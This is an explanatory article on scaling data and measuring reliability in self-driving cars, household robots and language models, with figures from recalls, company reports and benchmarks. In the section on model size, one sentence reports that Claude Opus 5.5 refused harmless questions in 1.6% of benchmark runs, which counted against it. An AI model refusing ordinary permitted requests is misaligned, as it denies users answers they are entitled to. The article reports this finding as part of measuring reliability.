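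Developers can also choose data without deciding in advance which scenes matter. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a method called MOSAIC. It divides a pool of driving clips into groups, for example by city, and ranks the clips within each group using the current model's performance on them. Small training runs then measure how much the model improves when it gets more clips from one group. For each group, MOSAIC fits the formula:

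gain = a (1 − e^(−n/k))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, n is the number of clips added, a is the most that the group can contribute, and k determines how quickly its benefit levels off. MOSAIC then builds the training set one clip at a time, each time choosing from the group with the largest expected gain. In one experiment, it first added clips from Boston and Singapore, then mostly from Pittsburgh as the gains from the first two cities declined, and from Las Vegas only late in the process.

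The model in that experiment started at 72.0 on a score that combines nine measures of safe and lawful driving. Adding 4,000 random clips raised it to 80.4, and adding 4,000 clips chosen by MOSAIC raised it to 84.3. MOSAIC needed only 18% as many clips to match random selection. However, a simpler method that picks clips for variety reached 83.6, so most of the advantage over random selection didn't depend on measuring the clips' effect. Choosing the clips on which the model was least certain gave only 73.5, far worse than choosing at random, so the model's uncertainty about a clip is an unreliable guide to how much that clip will help.

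The experiments were small. Each clip lasts ten seconds, so 4,000 clips make up about 11 hours of driving, and the full pool was under 90 hours. MOSAIC is also designed to raise an average score on a validation set. If a dangerous situation never appears in that set, MOSAIC gives a clip no credit for teaching the model to handle it.

### Searching for the worst scenario

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want Mobileye's training to stop relying on the average. They give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary scenes and on every scene of this kind, and that such scenes make up one in a million. Halving the ordinary failures would improve the average about 5,000 times as much as fixing the motorcyclist scenes, so ordinary training has very little reason to fix them. If p(s) is the frequency of scenario s and L(s) is the average loss over many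 variations of it, the two objectives are:

average loss = sum over all scenarios s of p(s) · L(s)

worst-scenario loss = the largest L(s)

How often a scenario occurs has no effect on the second objective, so the motorcyclist scenes take priority. Averaging the loss within each scenario also matters, because if the objective were the worst loss on any single example, one wrongly labelled picture could dominate training. Unlike a labelling error, a real weakness recurs when the scene changes slightly.

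Mobileye's tool Meteor searches for these weaknesses with a model that interprets images and text. The model describes a failure in general terms, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden from view. Meteor then searches millions of hours of indexed recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the driving model does unusually badly on them too. If so, Meteor adds them to the training data, and if the recordings contain too few examples, it generates artificial video. This combines the common practices of *fleet mining* (searching a fleet's recordings for rare events) and simulation.

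The idea addresses a defect of average loss, but the post gives no figures for how much Meteor has reduced failures. Used alone, the new objective would also lead to some strange priorities. Developers could prioritise an aeroplane on the road, one of Mobileye's own examples, over a slightly less severe weakness that endangers pedestrians every day. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that a long average time between failures remains necessary, so developers would need to track both measures.

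A more basic limit is that the search covers only scenarios that Meteor can describe and then find or generate. Its analysis starts from failures on the training set, so it can't start from a danger that no recording contains. Automated search makes the list of known hazards grow faster, but it doesn't show how many are still missing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the long tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", which may be true of many visible hazards.

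### Faults that came back

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and Waymo's software already had features for this. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault when it changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars stopped for a bus but then drove on while children might still be crossing, because the software wrongly determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

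The software had long included a feature that moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles, and this feature caused the problem only when combined with the new prediction method. This was a new combination of familiar parts, but it was in the software rather than on the road. An open-loop test could easily miss the mistake, because it came after the car had correctly begun to stop.

Waymo identified the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September, through its own monitoring. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo's engineers wrote a fix that stopped the cars from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled 3,067 cars, which meant formally reporting the repair it had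 already made. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo reassured it about the updates in a letter of 5 November, School Bus Fleet reported. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that can't explain the violations in January. The district's total reached 24 that month, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

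One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles. The November fix could not have prevented this, because the wrong answer came from a person.

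In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's school bus fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo reports no citations since March. This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many buses the cars met.

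Waymo has used targeted data as well as new code. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it had collected examples of different bus light patterns and conditions with the school district and had seen a material improvement since its software update.

Freeway work zones have also caused trouble more than once. The closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026 came only months after the June recall, and it is unclear whether they had the same cause as the earlier incidents. Waymo's drivers had already encountered construction zones and road closures often enough for Baniodeh and colleagues to include them in their 2025 data set.

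A larger fleet exposes such faults sooner. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about half a million driverless miles a day, so a fault that occurs once in a million miles would have shown up about every two days. But engineers still had to find the cause and fix it, and the school-bus fault itself came from a software change. A fleet that finds every fault quickly will still have failures if new releases keep adding faults.

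### How much a learned model can replace

Waymo's cars rely on more than a learned driving model. They use detailed maps and combine cameras with lidar and radar, so one type of sensor can sometimes detect what another misses. They operate only in approved areas and conditions, which keeps them out of many unfamiliar situations. Remote assistants respond when the software requests help, but this works only if the software detects that it needs help and the assistant gives the right answer. Waymo's low crash rate therefore reflects the whole system and can't show how safe the learned model would be alone.

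Companies disagree about how much of this a better model could replace. Traditional self-driving software has separate modules that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and each module passes on only the information its designers chose. According to Naumann and colleagues, the main arguments for using a single end-to-end model instead are that no information gets lost between modules and that every part trains towards the same goal. A model that receives the raw images could learn what a bus's flashing lights mean without anyone listing them as an input.

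Supporters also cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe this as the implicit strategy of much of the field, but consider it too slow a route to safe driving. They object that a recording of a human driver shows what the driver did but not why, so a model may learn to stop when other cars stop instead of looking for the cause. A car that had learned this shortcut would have got the wrong cue from the several vehicles that drove past the bus in Austin on 12 January.

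The choice of sensors is separate from the choice of an end-to-end design, although the two often go together. Zheng and colleagues' end-to-end model used lidar. Naumann and colleagues used cameras, and found that with 512 hours of data, going from one camera to three left overall accuracy about the same but improved lane changes and turns by 4% to 5%. Most driving is lane keeping, so most of this benefit didn't show in the average. An extra sensor could likewise matter a lot in rare conditions but hardly affect an overall score.

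Tesla is the best-known company to bet on end-to-end learning with cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, and its customers' cars can collect recordings from far more places than a taxi fleet visits. If breadth of data matters most, this is a serious advantage. But Tesla doesn't publish its driverless mileage in full, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable crash rate or tell from public data how well the approach works without a driver.

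The NVIDIA plateau is not strong evidence against Tesla either. Those models had only tens of millions of parameters and no memory of earlier images, and the closed-loop test used two highway scenarios. A better test would increase an end-to-end model's size and data tenfold several times, add no targeted data, and count each type of closed-loop failure separately. A company with cars on the road has little reason to run this test, because it would have to leave known faults unfixed to see whether scale alone removed them.

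## How robots perform in places they have never seen

Researchers can run experiments with robots that would be too dangerous with cars. A robot arm that knocks over a mug endangers nobody, so researchers can keep adding training data, leave the robot's faults unfixed and count its failures in real rooms. Homes are also a more open world than roads, because no lanes, signals or laws determine where a family keeps its mugs or what lies on the bedroom floor.

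### What the models take in and put out

A *robot foundation model* is a large neural network that can control robots on many tasks. It takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction in words, and outputs motor commands. For example, when Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) is given the instruction "clean the bedroom", it first generates a smaller step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the next second of movement as 50 motor commands. Developers usually start from a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, so the model can recognise a pillow before it learns to control a robot.

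Language models learn from text that people had already written for their own purposes. Nobody records grip and joint angles while doing housework, so robot developers have to produce their own data, usually by having a person steer a robot through each task. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a paper from the electronics company Xiaomi, this is slow and costly, and the recordings tend to repeat a few tasks in a few places. Some companies therefore record people at work with wearable devices or handheld grippers. Xiaomi has gathered over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers, and the robotics company Generalist has over half a million hours. Generalist's data is slightly more than the 447,000 hours in Waymo's largest driving study, but it has to cover far more kinds of task.

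### More places or more repetitions

The main controlled study of how robots cope with new places is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Each model learned a single task. In one task, the robot picked up a bottle, poured water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In another, it placed a computer mouse on a mat, facing forward.

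They trained models on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, each with its own bottle or mouse. They then tried each model 40 times in eight new places with new objects. Testers awarded up to three points for each step, and they ran competing models in random order to limit bias. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 fell roughly as a power law in the number of places, n:

pouring water: shortfall = 1.068 / n^0.579

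placing the mouse: shortfall = 1.263 / n^0.683

A score of 0.99 would take about 1,200 places by the second formula and about 3,200 by the first. Each additional nine in the score would take 29 to 53 times as many places, which is a large increase but far smaller than the 2,100 times that the slowly improving system in the invented table needs. However, both formulas are based on six data points, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge are too few to tell whether the shortfall would eventually stop shrinking before it reached zero.

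Robots trained on about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places were tested in new places on four tasks, including folding towels and unplugging a charger. They succeeded in 142 of 160 trials, with success rates between 85% and 92.5% depending on the task. Four people collected the data for two of the tasks in one afternoon.

Adding demonstrations in the same places helped much less. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place, or about 400 in total with 8 places and 1,600 with 32. Shortcut learning would explain this. If a model trained in a single kitchen finds the mug by the pattern on the tablecloth, only data from a kitchen with a different tablecloth can correct it. Collecting data in more places still counts as scale alone, but hours of data are a poor measure of scale if most come from the same rooms.

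### Broad data against local data

Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, found the same pattern with small robots that drive along pavements. Their data came from an online game in which players steer real robots. After cleaning, they had 4,565 hours of data from 161 locations in 35 countries. They tested their models on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, driving a total of 125 km. They divided the routes into 30 segments of 30 to 90 metres. A segment counted as a success if the robot came within 10 metres of its end without getting stuck, leaving the route permanently or needing a person to prevent harm.

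One comparison of three models directly measures how much worse a robot performs in a place it has never seen. The first model learned from 3,600 hours of data from 153 locations, none of them test sites. The second learned from the same data plus 25 hours from each test site, and the third learned only from the 25 hours from the site where it drove.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 metres | Distance to first failure |
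|---|---|---|
| Other locations only | 0.86 | 64 m |
| Other locations and test sites | 0.67 | 123 m |
| Test site only | 1.86 | 39 m |

Models trained on broad data did better than models trained only on local data. The single-site models tended to repeat the route they had learned regardless of the destination, and the Botswana model always drove straight ahead. Adding local data to the broad data changed the success rate per segment very little, but it nearly doubled the distance to the first failure. Those distances come from only about a dozen runs per model, and at three of the four sites the local data included the test route.

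The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar places had become fairly small, but even with local data the robot needed help about every 150 metres. A system can therefore perform almost as well in new places as in familiar ones and still be unreliable in both.

Training on data from more locations reduced failures, but slowly. The failure rate fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.229, so doubling the number of locations cut it by about 15%, and halving it would take about 21 times as many. Beyond about two hours per location, more data from the same places made almost no difference. The most common failure was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn. Suomela and colleagues suspect that the causes are noisy direction readings in the training data and the lack of longer-term planning. If so, collecting data from more countries would be an inefficient way to reduce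 these failures, and a better compass might help more.

Another study shows this kind of hardware limit more clearly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a peg into a hole. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, failures fell with an exponent of 0.72, so a tenfold cut takes about 25 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres the exponent was 0.19, and the same cut would take over 180,000 times as many. They fitted this formula to the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate:

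log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance, c is the tightest clearance the system can manage, and m and n are constants. As P approaches c, the amount of data needed grows without bound. For the peg, c was about 2.35 millimetres. Adding a wrist camera or using better demonstrations lowered c, but adding more demonstrations of the same kind could not. Each point on the curves comes from a single training run, so the exact value of c is uncertain. This task had none of the unfamiliarity of a new kitchen, so a robot's precision can reach a limit even in familiar conditions.

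### What the companies report

The studies so far used small models, most of them for a single task. Companies have trained much larger models and done most of the testing themselves.

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model had learned from about 400 hours of recordings from the same type of mobile robot, along with data from other robots and the web. When trained on data from about 100 environments, it performed almost as well as a version that had also trained on data from the test homes. The success rate gives credit for partly completed tasks, so a robot that puts away four dishes out of five scores 80%. When asked to put unfamiliar kinds of object in a drawer, π0.5 moved 94% of them. A version trained without web data moved 74%, and one trained without recordings of stationary robots in many other homes moved only 31%. The announcement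 gives no trial counts for these figures, but the differences are large and again suggest that varied training data helps.

Its successor, π0.7, was tested on new tasks as well as in new places. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe 14 tests in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, where the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row. They also tested it on tasks for which they had deliberately collected no data, such as pressing the plunger on a coffee maker. Success rates were often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. In one of these pairings, a type of robot with no laundry data folded shirts 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, steering that robot through the task for the first time, managed 80.6% over 30 attempts.

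When Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the fifth of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, it did much worse on new tasks than a version retrained without a random fifth. They also found that adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse, but the same recordings improved it when each was labeled for quality and speed. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new, because such a large collection may contain a related movement under another name.

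Generalist reports higher success rates on a narrower kind of test. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presented a model trained on 270,000 hours of data. The model's error in predicting the next action fell as a power law in the amount of data. Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that such errors don't reliably predict success on a real task, so this result doesn't establish how fast failures fall. GEN-0 reached up to 99% success in some cases, but its best results used over 550 hours of task-specific data.

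Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, needed only about one hour of robot data per task. The company reports 99% success at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, compared with an average of 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for models without the general training. It doesn't give the number of trials behind the 99%, but it reports runs without a failure, including 86 folded T-shirts, over 100 packed phones and over 1,800 packed blocks. A robot with a 99% success rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure, so the phone run is consistent with that rate. The chance for 1,800 attempts is about one in 70 million, so the success rate on blocks must be much higher than 99%. However, these tests measured repetition of chosen tasks, not performance in unseen homes. GEN-1 also combines more data with reinforcement learning, human guidance and other new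 methods, so its gains may not come from scale alone, and Generalist acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%.

### Laundry in unseen homes

The strongest result in unfamiliar places comes from Sunday, a company that makes a household robot. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the robot folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. Sunday used no data from the test homes or their clothes to train the robot for the task. Company staff graded every attempt twice, under rules fixed beforehand. The test covered nine types of garment, from shorts to blouses, but excluded socks, underwear and accessories. Imperfect folds counted. About 74% of the completed folds got full marks for neatness, and 98% got at least four stars out of five.

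Sunday also compared performance in familiar and new conditions. It gave each version of the model the same laundry training and varied only the amount of general data used to train it beforehand. Without general data, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% in new ones. With an eighth of the data, it succeeded 100% of the time in familiar conditions and 90% in new ones, and with all the data, 100% in both. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so by the rule of three, the true failure rate in new conditions could be about 6% even with all the data. This is still some of the best evidence that scale can close most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places, at least for one task.

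Sunday's result is weaker evidence that scale alone produced the 99.1% success rate, and the company itself says that "Scale alone is not enough." Sunday also trained models on random portions of its general data. Going from an eighth to a half of the data cut failures from 56% to 36%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32. At that exponent, doubling the data again should have left failures near 29%, but the full model failed only 0.9% of the time, so something else probably contributed. Sunday may have put more work into the full model's laundry training, since it describes running the robot, finding its failures and using targeted data to train it to overcome them. Choosing the general data for quality also helped. Half of the data, chosen this way, gave 92% success, compared with 64% for a random half.

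Xiaomi's tests come closer to isolating the effect of scale. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports success rates on four chores, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in unseen places with unseen objects. The researchers varied how much handheld-gripper data the model learned from before they trained it on these chores in other places. Its success rate was 26% without any handheld-gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. A model with twice as many parameters reached 79%.

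As the recordings increased from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, failures fell from 47% to 25%. That gives an exponent of about 0.30, the same as for the slowly shrinking system in the invented table. If the trend continued, cutting failures to 1% would take around 800 million hours of recordings, about 8,000 times as much as Xiaomi has. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from one eightfold increase and assumes the later robot training stays the same. Still, it suggests why companies that want 99% success don't rely on collecting more of the same kind of recordings.

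### A test with hundreds of tasks

Each company chooses its own tasks, so their percentages can't be compared. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by providing a shared benchmark, a simulation with 365 kitchen tasks and 2,500 different kitchens. Researchers train models on 100 human demonstrations of each of 300 tasks, then test them on 50 tasks of three kinds. Some tasks require a single skill, such as opening a drawer, some require a sequence of skills that was in the training data, and the rest require a new sequence.

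| Model | Single skills | Familiar sequences | New sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 16.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 (NVIDIA) | 43.0% | 9.6% | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% | 46.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% | 57.4% |

The benchmark's creators measured the first two rows, and the other two come from Xiaomi's paper. A version of that paper on Xiaomi's site gives its average as 57.6%. Some of the benchmark's creators work at NVIDIA, so only the π0.5 result comes from researchers with no stake in the model. Its 16.9% doesn't contradict Physical Intelligence's much higher figures, because the robot, the tasks and the simulated images were all different. The difference does show that a success rate is a poor guide to performance outside the conditions of its test.

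Progress has been fast, but robots still struggle with new sequences. These sequences are about as difficult in themselves as the familiar ones, and the creators ran this test in kitchens from the training data. The drop from 57.1% to 32.1% therefore comes mostly from the new combination of steps rather than the room. ABot-M0.6 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 are almost equal on single skills, but Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds four times as often on new sequences, so a high score on single skills is evidently a poor guide to how well a robot can combine those skills in new ways.

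In another experiment on the benchmark, Nasiriany and colleagues first trained a model on human demonstrations of either 50 or 300 tasks, then gave it a small number of demonstrations of the test tasks. On sequences not included in the first stage of training, success rose from 23.8% with 50 tasks to 32.3% with 300. Adding 1,615 hours of automatically generated demonstrations, about four times the amount of human data, lowered it to 22.7%. The generated demonstrations covered only 60 single-skill tasks and varied in quality. The increase from 50 to 300 tasks also meant six times as many demonstrations, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement, but the later drop shows that a larger data set can lead to worse performance.

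### What 90% and 99% mean at home

Suppose a household robot does 50 tasks a day. With a 90% success rate, it fails five times a day on average and has only about two days a year without a failure. At 99%, it fails about every other day, at 99.9% about once every three weeks, and at 99.99% about twice a year.

The tests are usually too small to measure these rates precisely. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate and the number of failures a day that range implies at 50 tasks a day.

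| Test result | Plausible success rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 4.1 to 6.0 |
| 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% | 0.1 to 2.7 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 98.2% to 99.5% | 0.3 to 0.9 |

After 99 successes in 100 trials, the robot might fail anywhere from nearly three times a day to once in eleven days. A thousand trials at the same success rate would narrow that range to between about once a day and twice a week. Sunday's 778 successful folds in 785 attempts are consistent with a success rate of 98.2% to 99.6%, or one failure in every 55 to 230 garments.

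These ranges are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. Folding twenty garments on the same bed is closer to one test in one home than to tests in twenty homes. Sunday reports its results by garment, starting position and sheet colour, but not by home, so the seven failures could have been spread across homes or concentrated in one. If they were concentrated in one, the robot would be much less reliable there than the average suggests.

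### Early progress or narrow tasks

These results may mean that general-purpose robots are at an early stage of the progress self-driving cars have already made. Success rates are rising quickly, and the controlled studies show that data from more places reliably reduces failures. On this view, robots lack only the years of collecting data and fixing failures that turned Waymo's test cars into a taxi service. Robots also have some advantages over cars, since they can usually stop safely and can try again after a mistake such as dropping a sock.

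High scores may instead come from narrowing the task. Both models that scored around 99% had been trained for the specific jobs they were tested on. On new tasks, π0.7 succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time, and the best model on RoboCasa365's new sequences succeeded 32% of the time. A robot that folds laundry successfully 99% of the time may be no better at other tasks, such as cooking.

The history of self-driving cars supports parts of both readings, because Waymo also became reliable by limiting its cars to approved streets and conditions, and it has since expanded both. For robots, the amount of training each additional task requires is what matters, and it seems to be falling. GEN-0's best results used hundreds of hours of task-specific data, while GEN-1 needed about one hour per task, although the tasks differ. Sunday taught its robot four new folding techniques with one demonstration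 each and tested each technique on one garment the model hadn't trained on. People can also talk π0.7 through a new task, such as loading an air fryer, and then use their instructions to train it to do the task alone.

Making new tasks easy to teach would make narrowness much less of a problem, but robots would still face rare situations within each task. A cat asleep in the laundry basket may turn up once in several thousand loads, so a test of 785 garments is unlikely to include it. The robot would then have to do something nobody had demonstrated. Generalist observed its model improvising in unexpected situations, for example by changing hands to regrasp a part, but notes that improvisation can also be a liability, because success includes avoiding actions the robot should not take. A success rate that counts only finished folds wouldn't show whether the robot had harmed the cat.

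Existing scaling laws also don't predict what will happen once robots are in homes. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that most of them describe how a model improves before deployment, or how extra computation helps on a single attempt, not how a working robot turns its own experience into lasting skills. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) adds that it is still unclear which problems on a new robot can be solved with more data and which need engineering specific to that robot. Household robots will face both unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar tasks, and the evidence that broad data helps is already strong for rooms but much weaker for tasks.

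## How often language models fail at easy tasks

Folding several hundred garments takes a robot many hours, but a language model can answer the same question a thousand times in an afternoon. Researchers can therefore measure how often a language model fails much more precisely, and can see whether it fails on the same questions each time. Easy questions are especially informative because a hard task may be beyond the model's ability, whereas a mistake on a question that most people can answer in a minute is a sign of poor reliability.

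### Counting repeated attempts

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each question in a test right. Its chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 99.99%, and its chance of answering correctly all four times (pass^4) is 65.6%. A second model always gets the same nine questions in ten right and the tenth wrong, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. If each question were asked only once, both models would score about 90%, although the first model's failures are intermittent and the second's are persistent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts would remove most of the intermittent failures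 but none of the persistent ones.

Pass@k is useful when somebody can check the results, but pass^k is the better measure when nobody checks them. For example, a programmer who gets four proposed repairs for a bug can run the tests on each and needs only one that works.

### Easy questions in 2024

Researchers noticed early on that language models could fail at easy questions while getting much harder ones right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models had to add numbers, unscramble anagrams, name cities, answer science questions and reformat information, with 15 natural wordings for each type of task. The researchers also estimated how hard people would expect each question to be.

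Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. "Less reliable" in the title refers to where the remaining errors fell and how easily users could notice them. A user who has watched a model add two 50-digit numbers won't expect it to get 3913 + 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest ones. The main exception to these failures on easy questions was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

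The errors also became harder to spot. Early models often gave no usable answer, which alerted the user to the failure. Later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and people who checked these answers often accepted them. Rewording a question affected the later models less, although they still answered some questions differently when the wording changed.

The study left out models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later published examples from OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first such models, which unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given the scrambled letters of "yummy". These examples show that a reasoning model can still fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one, but they can't show how often this happens.

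### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's benchmark Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, measures how often current models fail at easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues began with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kind. They kept a question only if it was simple, needed no expertise and would make a wrong answer look absurd. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

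The final set has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three variants with the same logic but different names, order or layout. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without tools such as web search or a calculator, and estimated pass@4 and pass^4 from the six results. For example, if a model gets five of the six right, five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain only correct answers, so its pass^4 is one third. Multiplying the pass^4 values of the four prompts gives the probability of getting all 16 attempts at a family right.

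The table includes three older models that Kelly and colleagues tested for reference: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 91.5% | 81.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3% | 85.8% | 76.8% | 47.3% |
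| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 92.2% | 73.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 percentage points on single attempts but by 29 on whole families. The gap inevitably widens because a family counts as failed if any of its 16 attempts is wrong. More surprisingly, both models do much better on families than their single-attempt scores suggest. If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 attempts right only 70% of the time (0.978^16), and Claude Opus 5.5 only 23%. Their failures must therefore cluster on particular prompts.

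GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 runs. Judging from its pass@4, roughly nine-tenths of these came from about 11 prompts that it never got right, so running it again would hardly ever change the result. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families comes from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

The failures don't cluster nearly as much by family. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model got the other three right on all six runs. So the model usually has the skill that the family tests but fails because of some detail in one prompt. Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three prompts. Taking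 a vote among several models would therefore help less than one might hope. These variants are ordinary edits, unlike the hostile strings that attackers search for.

### Larger models, newer models and more reasoning

Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so the only rough guide to size is how each company ranks its products. The smallest models do worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite makes no mistakes in 18.6% of families, GPT-6 Luna in 25.6% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 41.6%. Some of their errors are mistakes in simple text procedures, and in 42 cases the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

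The ranking is less regular near the top. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, compared with 80.5% for the flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6%, compared with 63.0% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Both differences are within the margin of error. Opus also lost about 4 points because it refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of runs, and Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures.

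Newer releases do far better than older ones, but the way the researchers chose the prompts exaggerates the difference. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they selected the variants in a similar way. This removed the questions that all five models answered reliably, so the scores are lower than they would be on everyday easy questions. A later model that made just as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, would also score better than those five, because the researchers selected questions that the five had trouble with.

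GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer starting point because it wasn't used for this selection. The failure rate on single attempts fell from 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Part of this fall could come from the selection, since GPT-5.6 Sol may share weaknesses with GPT-5.5, one of the original five models. But a nearly sixfold fall is probably too large for the selection to explain all of it. OpenAI's newer models differ in training as well as size, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from scale alone.

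Later progress was mostly in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on prompts that the older model could sometimes solve, but it failed all four attempts at a prompt about as often. GPT-6 Astra got 98.0% of prompts right at least once in four attempts (pass@4), and GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9%. The top five models all have a pass@4 between 97.0% and 98.4%.

The failure rate seems to have reached a floor, but the evidence is weak because it comes from about a dozen prompts per model and two releases a few months apart. Some of the remaining failures may be faults in the test. When the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the wrong answers, it flagged about 0.3% of all runs as possibly correct or defensible. If those runs were spread evenly across the models, they would make up about an eighth of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors. As models improve, their scores depend more on whether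 the answer key is right.

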